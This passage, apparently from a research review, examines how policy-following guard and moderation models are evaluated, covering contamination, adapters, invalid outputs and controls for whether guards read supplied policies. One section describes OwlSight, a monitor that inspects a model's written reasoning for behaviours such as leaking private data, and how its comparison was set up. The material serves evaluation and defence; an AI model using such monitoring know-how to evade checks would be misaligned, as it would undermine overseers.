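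Three people checked 743 training examples, chosen to have longer policies and dialogues than usual. Their verdicts matched the labels on 92.6% of the examples, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85.

The team made the 543 test dialogues separately from the training set. They crossed 12 kinds of business impact with 16 failure modes, such as rules that require counting. For each combination, they created a policy and described how the chatbot would break or follow it, then used language models to help turn the description into a dialogue. No rule in the test set appears in the training set.

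The kappa of 0.85 applies only to the training labels. For the test set, annotators rechecked 25 dialogues. They agreed with one another on all 25 and with the label on 24 (96%, with a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 80–99%).

Most of the test rules probably belong to categories covered in training, since the training topics include returns, privacy law and tone. Some may also have near-equivalents among the training rules. One test rule printed in the paper, "Do not share internal company policies", appears word for word in the instructions GPT-4o followed when labeling the training data. The guard doesn't train on those instructions, so this isn't a leak, but a rule this ordinary could easily resemble one of the 5,000 training rules. Measuring how similar each test rule is to its closest training rule, and reporting accuracy by similarity, would show how much the overlap affects the results.

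The main results compare F1 on DynaBench with average F1 on six ordinary safety benchmarks:

| Model | Safety benchmarks | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | 60.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.1% | 13.1% |
| WildGuard | 80.0% | 20.9% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.5% | 22.0% |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | 79.5% | 65.2% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.1% | 73.1% |

GuardReasoner-8B and DynaGuard-8B score almost the same on the safety benchmarks but differ by 51 points on DynaBench, so skill at recognizing common harms does not carry over to business rules.

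New subjects don't seem to be the main difficulty for DynaGuard-8B. It erred on only 1.4% of the cases about industry-specific policies, but on 53% of those that require counting, 61% of those with multi-clause rules, and 73% of those that depend on factual knowledge. These rates are imprecise because the 543 dialogues are spread across 16 failure modes, an average of only 34 per mode.

Hoover's group also tested transfer to new categories by training one version of Qwen3-4B only on DynaBench, which contains no standard safety categories, and another only on safety datasets.

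| Training data | F1 on WildGuard's safety test | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| Safety datasets | 79.6% | 33.3% |
| DynaBench | 68.0% | 75.4% |

Training on business rules raised the safety score by 27 points, while safety training raised the DynaBench score by less than 7. This suggests that varied rules prepare a model better for a new category than a fixed list of harms does. But transfer is easy to show on the safety test, since Qwen3-4B already had a default notion of harm and may mainly have learned to flag more.

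DynaBench's violating and complying dialogues test whether a guard can apply a new rule to different conduct. But each dialogue is paired with only one policy, so the benchmark has no flip pairs, in which a second policy reverses the label of the same dialogue. A guard can therefore score well on new rules but poorly on flip pairs, as the removal probe by Li and colleagues suggests for DynaGuard-8B.

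### Held-out policies with close relatives in training

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on unseen posts and a random selection of policy variants held out of training. The variants come in families, so a random selection is likely to leave close relatives of the held-out variants in the training data. Suppose a harm area has 20 variants in five families of four, and testers hold out four variants at random. The chance that a given held-out variant has no relative left in training is 1 in 969.

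The test therefore mostly covers policies that fall between those seen in training. This matches the claim by Chakrabarti's group that a model trained on a very broad and a very narrow policy learns to apply "any policy formulation between these extremes". The results are useful for a platform whose hate speech policy is a little stricter than average, but they are weaker evidence for a platform whose policy is stricter than any in training or covers a different subject. To test these cases, the group could hold out every variant at the strictest level, or train on six of the seven harm areas and test on the seventh.

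The group also used Ethos, a public hate speech dataset whose definition of hate speech differs from the one in the group's policies. CoPE and GPT-4o both had an F1 of 84%, which the group takes as a sign of strong generalization to unseen policies. But Llama Guard 3 scored 83% and ShieldGemma 82%, even with fixed taxonomies. On the group's own hate speech test, CoPE scored 91%, Llama Guard 3 74% and ShieldGemma 80%. It seems a model can do well on Ethos without relying much on the policy it is given, so CoPE's result there doesn't show much about how it handles new policies.

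Other tests use new content but not new kinds of rules. The out-of-domain half of *AgentPolicyForge* has 304 episodes from 67 scenarios in groups absent from its source data, but its policies come from the same families. It tests whether a guard can apply familiar kinds of rules in new settings.

Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, paired 733 records of web agents' actions with 2,195 policies to make a benchmark of about 60,000 cases. Their standard split puts all the cases from a given record in either training or test. But each policy appears in 27 cases on average, so almost every test policy probably also appears in training, paired with other records.

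They also trained several versions of their guard, each on four of five web domains, and tested each version on the domain left out. The domains include a map service, a code-hosting site and an online shop. Average accuracy was 93.3% on the training domains and 90.8% on the domain left out. Each policy belongs to only one domain, so the guard had not seen the test policies in training either.

This is good evidence of transfer between websites, but GPT-4o drafted the policies for all five domains in the same short format. One of them, a ban on submitting a form with mandatory fields left empty, could apply to a shop as well as a code-hosting site. The labels may also share a style, because a language model made most of them. When people relabeled 287 cases, they agreed with 89.8% of the original labels. The guard matched the labels more often than these people did, so its performance on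 a new website may partly reflect patterns it learned from the labeling model.

### AdaGuard and DynaGuard on each other's tests

A test made by another team changes the rules, content and labeling conventions all at once. Feng and colleagues compared their AdaGuard models with DynaGuard on both teams' tests. The table gives each model's accuracy and includes three models from other teams for reference. One of these, Jev, is a hosted model that returns a probability of violation for each rule.

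| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-0.6B | 82.6% | 51.4% |
| AdaGuard-4B | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-4B | 67.3% | 74.2% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72.1% | 80.9% |
| Jev | 82.4% | 83.6% |

AdaGuard-8B leads DynaGuard-8B by 25 points on AdaptiveSafety and trails it by 3 on DynaBench. Each guard scores higher than the other on the test that its own team built alongside its training data. The most extreme case is AdaGuard-0.6B, which scores 82.6% on AdaptiveSafety, higher than every model outside its family, but on DynaBench is barely better than always answering "no violation".

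We can estimate how much of this comes from the tests' difficulty by looking at the three reference models, which all score 1 to 9 points lower on AdaptiveSafety. DynaGuard-8B scores 16 points lower there, so difficulty leaves 7 to 15 points of its drop unexplained. AdaGuard-8B scores 13 points higher on AdaptiveSafety, even though it is the harder test, which implies an advantage of 14 to 21 points on its own team's material. These estimates are rough, partly because 103 of Gemini's outputs on AdaptiveSafety were invalid and count as errors.

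The advantage can come from familiarity with the type of data or the labeling conventions, rather than with the rules. AdaptiveSafety consists largely of records of agents using tools, while DynaGuard trained on conversations. In an example from the DynaBench labeling instructions, a rule applies only to enterprise customers, and the dialogue doesn't reveal whether the user is one. Under those instructions, such a case counts as not violated. A guard trained on these labels can learn that convention, but a guard from another team would have to guess it because it isn't in the policy.

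Feng's group says that its DynaBench result "does not establish zero-shot transfer". DynaGuard-8B's lead on DynaBench is only modest evidence that specialized training helps, since GPT-5.2 and Jev both score higher.

*UniGuard* (2026) reports a similar result from a training experiment. Adding policies from the training part of Wen's benchmark raised a small guard's score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3, but only slightly improved its scores on DynaBench and on ATBench, another agent benchmark.

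### Familiar and held-out image policies

PolicyShiftBench lets evaluators compare results on familiar and held-out policies within one benchmark. Song and colleagues used 16 of its 28 policies in the first stage of training PolicyShiftGuard and held out the other 12. The second stage used 14 additional policies from outside the benchmark. No test images were used in training.

The held-out policies are new rules, but they cover categories that appeared in training and are built from the same recorded facts. For example, the guard had trained on a policy for creative communities that makes the same exception for nudity as the held-out medical policy and adds one for art.

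| Model | F1, familiar | F1, held-out | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 85.6% | 47.8% | 86.6% | 61.1% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8% | 67.0% | 86.3% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0% | 74.2% | 70.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 57.8% | 66.6% | 68.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.5% | 27.0% | 61.1% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.7% | 37.1% | 66.2% | 58.0% |

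Both PolicyShiftGuard models do much worse on the held-out policies, and the smaller one loses almost 38 points of F1. Part of the drop could be because the held-out half is harder. The halves differ in content. Nudity is the subject of 386 of the 1,000 familiar cases and 66 of the held-out ones, and cultural and religious sensitivity is the subject of 92 familiar cases and 255 held-out ones.

The 19 models that Song's group did not train help distinguish between the two explanations. They had no training advantage on either half, so a difference between their two scores reflects the content and the policies. F1 is lower on the held-out half for 14 of them, the same for GPT-5.4, and higher for four, including Gemini 3 Flash. The held-out half is therefore harder for many models, but not all.

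Accuracy gives a clearer comparison, since frequent flagging can also raise F1. The untrained models range from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 8, excluding Qwen3.5-2B, whose published scores are inconsistent. PolicyShiftGuard-7B loses 16 points and the 3B model loses 26, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain either drop. Compared with the untrained models, the 7B model loses 5 to 25 more points and the 3B model loses 14 to 34 more. These ranges are wide because no untrained model is an ideal match. The base models that Song's group started from would be the natural choice, but they score close to 50% on both halves, so their accuracy has little room to fall.

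A single policy also strongly affects the 7B model's result. The 150 held-out privacy cases all fall under one policy and account for about 127 of the model's 301 errors. Its accuracy on the other 850 cases is close to 80%, about 7 points below its score on the familiar half. With only 12 held-out policies, a different selection could have produced a much smaller or larger drop.

PolicyShiftGuard-7B has the highest average F1 in the paper, but that average includes the half of the test with policies seen in training. On the held-out half, Gemini 3 Flash has higher F1 and accuracy, although PolicyShiftGuard-7B handles more flip pairs correctly. The held-out scores are more relevant to an operator with its own policy.

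Song's group also tested PolicyShiftGuard-7B on SafeEditBench, whose five policies come from another team. Its F1, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, was 61.7%, compared with 48.7% for its base model. Some of what it learned evidently transfers to policies in another style.

### Public rules and pretraining data

A policy kept out of a guard's fine-tuning data may still appear in the data used to pretrain its base model. Platform rules and laws are on the public web, often with news reports and forum posts about how moderators applied them.

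*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 1,000 rules extracted from over 150 published documents, including the policies of Instagram and Reddit, guidance from bar associations, and the EU AI Act. GPT-4o refined and grouped the rules, so the benchmark does not simply copy the documents' wording, but a model may still know the documents.

Training a guard on a public rule does no harm if the operator uses that exact rule. But a test that uses public rules may overestimate how well the guard handles a private policy, because the guard could apply the rule it learned in training instead of the supplied one. This would also cause errors when a platform revises its rules.

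A guard model can score poorly on a policy even when the policy's text is public. In Kang's results, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 83.5% on cybersecurity but only 5.3% on the EU AI Act and 6.0% on GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If the pretraining data included these laws, the guard evidently did not learn from it to flag violations of them.

Test makers can check whether a guard model relies on memory by editing a public rule. Suppose a marketplace bans all sales of live animals, and the test version allows sales by registered breeders. A guard that still flags a registered breeder's advertisement may be applying the published rule. Test makers can also give the model the platform's name without its rules. If accuracy stays the same, the test result isn't evidence that the model used the supplied text, because it could have relied on memory or on its default notion of harm.

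Newly written policies avoid most of this problem. DynaBench's handwritten test rules were new in 2025 but have been public since, so later models may have trained on them. That could have raised the DynaBench scores of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Jev. If so, the comparison with AdaptiveSafety overstates how much harder AdaptiveSafety is. The published results don't show that this happened.

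The SafePyramid policies that Zhang's group built around invented concepts offer stronger protection against prior exposure, because a model trained before the concepts were invented can't have read about them. The guard must also learn each concept from the policy, so a low score may reflect that extra difficulty.

A simpler option is to generate new values for each test run. A program could replace the $100 refund limit with a random amount and compute the correct label from the size of the refund. This would prevent a model from relying on remembered labels, but it works only for rules with a number or similar detail that can be changed. For other rules, test makers would need to write policies after the model's release, keep them private, and replace them once they are published.

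## Giving the same policy to models with different input formats

A benchmark stores each policy as plain text, but guard models differ in the input they accept. One takes a numbered list of harm categories, another takes a guideline followed by a yes-or-no question, and some have no place for a policy. Evaluators therefore write an adapter for each model, which consists of a prompt template that presents the policy and the content, and code that turns the model's output into a verdict. A poor adapter can produce a low score even if the model can apply the policy.

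In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolated one part of the adapter, the output format. They gave general-purpose models a policy, a request from an AI agent (such as a refund) and evidence about who had authorized it. Half of the 160 test requests were authorized. In one setup, the model had to write out its decision along with the policy's requirements, its findings and its evidence. A second setup used the same prompt but forced the output into a fixed JSON structure, which contained no information about permissions.

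Without the fixed structure, Qwen3.5-9B gave no usable decision on 117 to 124 of the 160 requests in each of three runs, although none of its answers reached the length limit. With the structure, every answer was usable.

In a separate run without the structure, the model approved 10 of the 80 authorized requests and rejected 22 of the 80 unauthorized ones. Its answers on the other 58 unauthorized requests were unusable, and the system blocks a request when it can't read the answer. Its accuracy is 20% if unusable answers count as errors, but 56% if every blocked request counts as a rejection. With the fixed structure, accuracy counted the second way rises to 94%.

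### Where the policy goes

In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had to fit one written specification into the input formats of four guards. OwlSight is a monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes before its answer and decides whether a behavior described in the prompt, such as leaking private data, shaped that reasoning. The description includes criteria for "Applied" and "Not Applied", so it works much like a supplied policy.

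| Guard | Where the description goes | Output that the scoring code reads | Output limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | System prompt, as the policy | 0 or 1 | 4,096 tokens |
| ShieldGemma-9B | The guideline slot in its template | Yes or No | 8 tokens |
| Llama Guard 4 | A custom category, O1 | Safe or unsafe | 32 tokens |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Nowhere | Safe or Unsafe, under its own taxonomy | 128 tokens |

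Yan and colleagues chose all of these mappings before the evaluation, so they couldn't pick one after seeing which favored OwlSight. They also kept the raw outputs, so anyone who has them can rescore them without running the models again.

The setups still weren't equal, because Qwen3Guard never received the descriptions. The score is the share of "Applied" cases that a model flags multiplied by the share of "Not Applied" cases that it leaves alone, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0. Qwen3Guard scored 0 on seven of the eleven narrowly defined categories and 80.5% on jailbreaks. Without the descriptions, the zeros therefore suggest only that its built-in categories don't cover most of these behaviors.

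The other guards received the description but not always the full reasoning, because their inputs were cut off after 16,000 characters. OwlSight read long reasoning in overlapping windows that covered all of it. It was also the only model with a decision cutoff tuned on validation data. OwlSight averaged 69.6%, against 68.3% for the general-purpose Qwen3.8-Flash, and the tuned cutoff alone could explain a lead that small.

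Hoover and colleagues used a different adapter for Llama Guard when they tested it on DynaBench. They kept its 14 harm categories in the prompt and added the whole policy as a fifteenth, "Policy Violations". A rule limiting responses to three sentences therefore appeared in the same list as violent crimes and child exploitation, and the guard had to label a four-sentence recipe "unsafe". Its F1 of 13.1% partly reflects how it handles this odd category. If the scoring code read only the first line of the output, it would also have counted a flag under one of the original 14 categories as a violation of the operator's policy. Majumdar and colleagues avoided that problem by replacing Llama Guard's categories with Bluesky's.

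Some of the adapted guards' scores also varied widely between runs on DynaBench. Over six runs, WildGuard's F1 had a standard deviation of 18.6 points, compared with 0.4 for DynaGuard-8B on DynaBench and 0.4 for WildGuard on its own safety test. A single run with this adapter is therefore a poor measure of WildGuard's performance on DynaBench.

The output format can matter as much as where the policy is placed. GuardReasoner-8B trailed DynaGuard-8B by 51 points on DynaBench when both models reasoned before answering. When neither did, GuardReasoner-8B scored 51.1% and trailed by 21 points. Much of its apparent weakness on business rules may therefore come from how it produces its answer.

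Feng and colleagues put the supplied policy in Qwen3Guard's context, but the guard still used its own taxonomy and answered "Safe", "Controversial" or "Unsafe". The 8B version flagged 6 of the 267 violations in DynaBench and none of the compliant cases. One would expect so few flags when a guard applies its own harm categories to conversations about discounts and returns, so the result doesn't measure how well the model would apply the supplied rules if its prompt format included an instruction to use them.

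### One question or many

Some adapters query the model separately about each part of the policy. Shieldstral's format has three fields, for an instruction, a question and a document. Majumdar's group put the full Bluesky policy in the instruction field and the post in the document field, then called the model ten times per post, once for each harm label. If any label scored at least 0.5, they counted the post as unsafe and gave it the highest-scoring label. They called Mistral, the general-purpose model they used for comparison, once per post to choose a single label.

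Every extra question is another chance for a false alarm. If a model wrongly flags a harmless item with probability f on each of m independent questions, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)^m.

With f = 4% and ten questions, this is about 34%, which happens to match the share of random Bluesky posts that Shieldstral flagged, while Mistral flagged 10%. Shieldstral's errors on the ten labels are probably correlated, so the calculation doesn't prove that the ten calls caused the difference. Asking Shieldstral one question about the whole policy would test directly whether they did.

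The same problem gets worse with longer policies. Jev and the two Laya models return one probability per rule, and Feng and colleagues count a rule as violated if its probability is at least 0.5. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per rule, a compliant case has about a 10% chance of being flagged under a policy with 10 rules and a 63% chance under one with 100, the longest in AdaptiveSafety. Raising the cutoff for long policies would reduce these errors, but someone would then have to tune that setting in the adapter.

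Splitting a policy can also make the task easier, which is why GPT-4o labeled DynaBench one rule at a time. But a guard that gets one question per rule is doing a different task from one that gets the entire policy at once, so evaluations should report which format each score comes from.

### Invalid outputs and truncated inputs

In tests by Feng's group on AdaptiveSafety, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced 103 invalid outputs and GPT-5.2 produced two. Gemini's published accuracy of 72.1% counts invalid outputs as wrong. Its accuracy on the 897 valid answers alone is 80.4%. If every invalid output had contained the right verdict in the wrong format, counting those verdicts would have raised its overall accuracy to 82.4%. GPT-5.2 scored 76.1%, so which model ranks higher depends on how invalid outputs are scored.

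A model had to list the violated rules in the same order as the policy. Any other order made the answer invalid, so a model that found every violation could be scored as having missed them all. AdaGuard had been trained on this format, and the evaluation code put the rules in order for Jev and Laya, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini had to follow the convention from the prompt.

Ordering errors may explain some of Gemini's failures. Gemini gave no invalid outputs on DynaBench, where the published scores imply that every violating case has only one listed rule, so ordering errors can't occur. However, Feng and colleagues don't break down the 103 failures by cause, and the two datasets differ in other ways.

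YuFeng-XGuard, a guard that accepts custom risk definitions, had even more invalid outputs, with 139 on AdaptiveSafety. Its output limit was 128 tokens, compared with 512 for AdaGuard, 1,024 for DynaGuard and 2,048 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini. A higher limit might have helped, but the paper doesn't report whether the invalid outputs had reached the limit.

The Laya models' software accepts sequences of only 512 tokens for one version and 1,024 for the other, while the other local models had a prompt budget of 16,000. The software cut off text in every AdaptiveSafety case. On DynaBench, it cut off text in all 543 cases for the 512-token version and in 454 for the 1,024-token version. The models couldn't find violations in the missing text, and Feng's group warns against treating these scores as estimates of what the models can do with full inputs.

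### The Iris Content Guard comparison

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Reflection in November, compares a guard model with several others. The guard, which won the comparison, learned a 14-category safety policy during training and received no policy in its prompt. It reads a conversation once, returns a score for each category, and flags the item if any score reaches 0.5. Six other models received the same policy in their prompts, and Qwen3Guard used its own built-in policy.

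The test set has 3,195 user requests and 4,338 chatbot responses. The table shows each model's F1 at its default cutoff, then the share of harmful items it catches when its cutoff is set to flag at most 5% of safe ones.

| Model | Request F1 | Response F1 | Requests caught, 5% limit | Responses caught, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 89.0% | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 80.3% | 46.6% | 31.0% |
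| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 78.6% | 66.1% | 39.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 76.5% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 35.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 74.7% | 64.7% | 62.3% | 31.0% |
| Shieldstral | 73.5% | 71.0% | 40.4% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 78.4% | 73.9% | 43.2% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 64.0% | 64.1% | 47.1% | 64.9% |

The two Qwen3Guard rows come from the same model. The strict mapping counts "Controversial" as a violation, and the loose mapping counts it as safe. Qwen3Guard has the highest F1 among the other specialized guards on both requests and responses under the strict mapping, and the lowest on both under the loose one. The strict mapping flags 29.3% of safe requests, compared with 5.9% for the loose one. At the 5% limit, the two differ by less than four points, so the F1 gap mostly reflects where each mapping places the cutoff. The main charts average the two mappings' scores,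 which gives a score that no operator could get from either mapping.

Results at the 5% limit also depend on the adapter. For the prompted models, Ovalle and colleagues derive a score from the probability of the verdict word. After a long chain of reasoning, that probability is usually close to 0 or 1, so it barely separates doubtful cases from clear ones. When DeepSeek may flag 10% of safe requests, it catches 87.3% of harmful ones, almost the same as Iris Content Guard's 88.6%. At the 5% limit, it catches only 46.6%. Sampling several answers and using the share of "violation" verdicts might give a more useful score, but it would take more compute.

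The results are good evidence that a team whose rules match these 14 categories could use Iris Content Guard, particularly because the other models need about 2 to 14 times as much computation per item. But the results can't show which model is best at applying a supplied policy. Iris Content Guard learned the category boundaries from about 167,000 training records, while most of its competitors had only a written description. A guard can evidently come first on this test without reading a policy. An operator could ignore one of Iris Content Guard's 14 scores, but couldn't add an exception for medical advice without retraining the model.

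The group's results on ten public datasets depend heavily on which labels it kept. With the original labels, Shieldstral has the highest average F1, ahead of Iris Content Guard by 81.9% to 81.6% on requests and 85.3% to 82.0% on responses. Because those labels follow other policies, the group had DeepSeek and GLM-5.3-Flash judge every item under the group's own policy, then removed the 16% of items where both models disagreed with the label. On the remaining items, Iris Content Guard leads Shieldstral by 94.1% to 87.4% on requests.

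DeepSeek and GLM do the filtering, but they are also among the models being tested. If they give the same verdicts again, the filter removes exactly the items on which both would lose points. Filtering raises DeepSeek's average on requests by 17 points and Shieldstral's by less than 6. People or models outside the comparison should do the filtering.

### What a fair comparison should report

Researchers should publish the exact prompt they gave each model, with the policy filled in. Majumdar and colleagues say in their main text that Llama Guard received the complete Bluesky policy, but their appendix describes a version with only the labels and details. If the appendix is right, Llama Guard didn't receive the rationale, which makes up about half of the policy's 3,000 words.

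Evaluators should decide in advance how outputs map to verdicts and publish results under each reasonable alternative, as Ovalle's group did for the output "Controversial". They should count invalid outputs separately for violating and compliant cases, and report accuracy with and without the invalid outputs. They should also report how many inputs were truncated and whether the lost text came from the policy or the content.

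The reasoning setting and output limit matter because more reasoning doesn't help every model. Ovalle and colleagues ran the reasoning models at their highest setting in the main comparison, but at the 5% limit, Qwen3.8-27B caught 70.6% of harmful requests at its low setting and 66.1% at its highest. For harmful responses, it caught 57.2% at the low setting and 39.5% at the highest.

It also helps to vary the format and the model separately, as *PolicyGuard* (2026) does in testing classifiers for coding agents. It gives gpt-oss-safeguard-20b ordinary-prose and JSON versions of the same policy, and separately gives four models an identical policy file.

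Each guard that accepts a policy should be tested with both its native policy and the supplied one, each on content labeled under that policy. A guard that does well only with its native policy may be unable to apply new rules, or the adapter may present them badly. Sending the native policy through the new adapter helps distinguish these causes, because a drop in the score suggests that the adapter is at fault. Hoover's group found a fault in a similar way, by comparing its results with published ones. NVIDIA's NemoGuard scored 64.5% on WildGuard's test instead of the published 77.5%, and some of its JSON answers rated the user's message but left out the rating for the response.

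## Do reported gains show that the model reads the policy?

With a fair adapter, evaluators can tell which of two guards scored higher under a supplied policy, but not why. A guard can gain ten points on such a test without getting better at reading policies.

### Five explanations for a higher score

| Why the score might be higher | Control that isolates it |
|---|---|
| The guard reads policies better | Test flip pairs, and credit only items it labels correctly under both policies |
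| Its default harm notion is closer to the labels | Run the same items without the policy, and see how much of the gain remains |
| It flags more readily, or less readily | Compare the guards at the same false-alarm rate |
| It trained on rules in the benchmark's style | Test it on rules that another team wrote |
| It agrees with the model that made the labels | Rescore it on labels from people who haven't seen the model's labels |

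Several of these can be true at once, so a single control rarely settles the matter.

Running the test without the policy has a precedent in natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second. In 2018, researchers trained classifiers on the second sentence alone. These classifiers did much better than chance on popular datasets, so a model could get part of its score on those datasets without comparing the sentences.

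To test whether a guard reads the policy, researchers can hide the policy from the finished model, or train the same base model on the same data with the policies deleted. Retraining takes more work, but it also detects clues in the wording, like those that let Sadhu and colleagues' word-based classifiers do well on DynaBench.

*BabelSafe* (2026), which presents a multilingual benchmark, includes one of the few published tests of a guard with the policy removed. Without the policy, the F1 of the paper's own guard, BabelGuard-7B, fell from 0.97 to 0.95 on the benchmark's basic user requests and from 0.66 to 0.54 on chatbot responses. Because the guard did almost as well on the requests without the policy, its 0.97 is very little evidence that it reads the policy. The larger drop on responses is better evidence, but the policy raised recall there from 0.38 to 0.49, and it may just have made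 the guard more likely to flag responses in general.

A guard model can get impressive scores just by flagging content more or less readily. Piao and colleagues found that Llama Guard scored perfectly under the most permissive policy in SafeEditBench, where every image is safe, but scored 0 under three of the other four policies. If a guard gives only verdicts, evaluators can't set it to a chosen false-alarm rate, but they can check its precision and recall. Moving the cutoff for flagging usually raises one and lowers the other, so if both improve, something besides the cutoff has probably changed.

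AdaGuard and DynaGuard each win on their own team's test, probably because each was trained on rules written in a similar style. Song and colleagues list "overfitting to a fixed policy catalog" among the risks of releasing PolicyShiftBench.

Scoring guards by their agreement with the labeling model can rank a worse guard above a better one. If the labeling model mislabels 10% of the cases, a guard that applies every policy perfectly scores 90%, while one that copies the labeling model's answers scores 100%.

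Developers sometimes run a control on rival guards but not on their own. Li and colleagues criticized other models using a probe that removes the violated rule from the policy. Sadhu's group later ran this probe on LPG, the guard Li's group had built. LPG flagged 182 cases under the full policy, but switched to "safe" in only 44.5% of them once the violated rule was removed.

### What OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard results support

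In the technical report for its gpt-oss-safeguard models, OpenAI measured all-correct accuracy on an internal set with several policies in each prompt. It also used two public sets, ToxicChat and the moderation data it released in 2022. Safety Reasoner is OpenAI's internal guard.

| Model | All policies correct | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
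| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Fine-tuning raised the 120b model's score by 13.8 points on the internal test and by about 2.5 on each public set. But the internal test's all-correct score magnifies small differences. If errors are independent, the 13.8-point gain corresponds to about six points per policy if there are five policies, or three if there are ten. The larger gain therefore doesn't by itself show that the internal test measures policy reading and the public sets don't.

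The gain over the base model is still good evidence that the fine-tuning improved labeling under OpenAI's own policies. About 100 test items would be enough to rule out chance. The lead of 3.1 points over gpt-5-thinking is much less certain. Establishing it would take about 2,000 items if the two models' results were independent, and somewhat fewer with an item-by-item comparison. OpenAI doesn't report the number of items.

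The report also doesn't establish what caused the gain. OpenAI doesn't say how closely the test policies resemble those used in training, and it didn't run the models without the policies. A useful control would be to give the models only the policies' titles, such as "Harassment" and "Self-harm". If the fine-tuned model kept most of its lead, the lead would come mainly from a default understanding of these categories that is closer to OpenAI's.

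Scores on the public sets can't show whether the models read the policy, because the models didn't receive the policies the annotators used to label the data. For the 2022 set, OpenAI supplied its current internal policies, with one adapted to account for later changes. For ToxicChat, it supplied a short prompt adapted from some of those policies. A guard that followed these texts exactly would lose points wherever the original annotators had used a different definition. The scores do show that the models are competent at ordinary moderation.

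OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. These classifiers are not given a policy, so a model's high accuracy under one fixed policy is weak evidence that the model reads it.

The gain was smaller in an outside test. *CoPE-B-A4B*, a 2026 model card from Zentropi, which develops the CoPE guards, reports scores for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and its base model, gpt-oss-20b. Averaged over seven harm areas, the safeguard model's F1 score was 75% and the base model's was 72%. In five of the seven areas, the safeguard model had higher precision and lower recall than its base. On Zentropi's policies, much of the effect of OpenAI's fine-tuning seems to have been to raise the threshold for flagging content.

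### How much of CoPE's test a policy-blind guard can pass

CoPE's training data contains the same posts with contradictory labels under different policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that a model can't learn such data by relying on a general sense of harm, and that CoPE's scores on held-out posts and policies confirm that it interprets policies. The table gives F1 scores, with a dash where the paper gives none. ShieldGemma is Google's guard model.

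| Test set | CoPE | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, own set | 91% | 87% | 80% | 74% |
| Hate speech, Ethos | 84% | 84% | 82% | 83% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 85% | 60% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 78% | 73% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 52% | – |
| Toxicity | 90% | 75% | – | – |

The paper doesn't report a run with the policy removed, but the last two columns are a rough substitute. Chakrabarti's group treated both guards as having fixed taxonomies and matched each test to one of their built-in categories. That treatment is debatable for ShieldGemma, because *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes it as taking a written policy definition along with the content. If ShieldGemma received only its own definition of hate speech, a guard can reach 80% on CoPE's hate speech set without the supplied policy.

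That figure is plausible even for a test full of contradictory labels. Suppose a test has five policies, each stricter than the last, and six equally common kinds of post. The first kind breaks none of the policies, the second breaks only the strictest, the third breaks the two strictest, and so on until the sixth breaks all five. Two-thirds of the posts then have labels that depend on the policy. A classifier that ignores the policy and gives each post its more common label is right under 5, 4, 3, 3, 4 and 5 of the policies for the six kinds, or 24 times out of 30. Its accuracy and F1 are both 80%.

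In general, if vᵢ is the share of policies that item i violates, and every item appears under every policy, no classifier that gives each item a single verdict can have an accuracy above

ceiling = (1/n) × Σ max(vᵢ, 1 − vᵢ).

Test makers can compute this ceiling from the labels before they run any model. A score above it shows that the policy affects the guard's verdicts. CoPE's 91% would be well above the ceiling if the hate speech set resembled the example, but the paper doesn't report how often labels change between policies. In a test like DynaBench, where each item appears under only one policy, the ceiling is 100% and therefore uninformative, so test makers need a trained baseline instead.

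Different cutoffs account for some of CoPE's leads. On the hate speech set, ShieldGemma caught 98% of violations with a precision of 68%, while CoPE caught 93% with a precision of 89%. ShieldGemma returns a probability, so a cutoff above the usual 0.5 might have narrowed the gap. GPT-4o's 30% on harassment is a more extreme case, because everything it flagged was a violation but it flagged only 17% of the violations. It may have read the harassment policies narrowly or applied a stricter cutoff.

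CoPE also learned from labels that SafetyKit produced, and the test labels came from the same procedure. It could have learned how SafetyKit tends to interpret rules, along with the habits of the team that wrote the policies. Other people defined and labeled Ethos, so CoPE's small lead there could mean that much of its lead elsewhere came from familiarity with those interpretations and habits. Alternatively, the lead may be small because guards can do well on Ethos without relying much on the policy.

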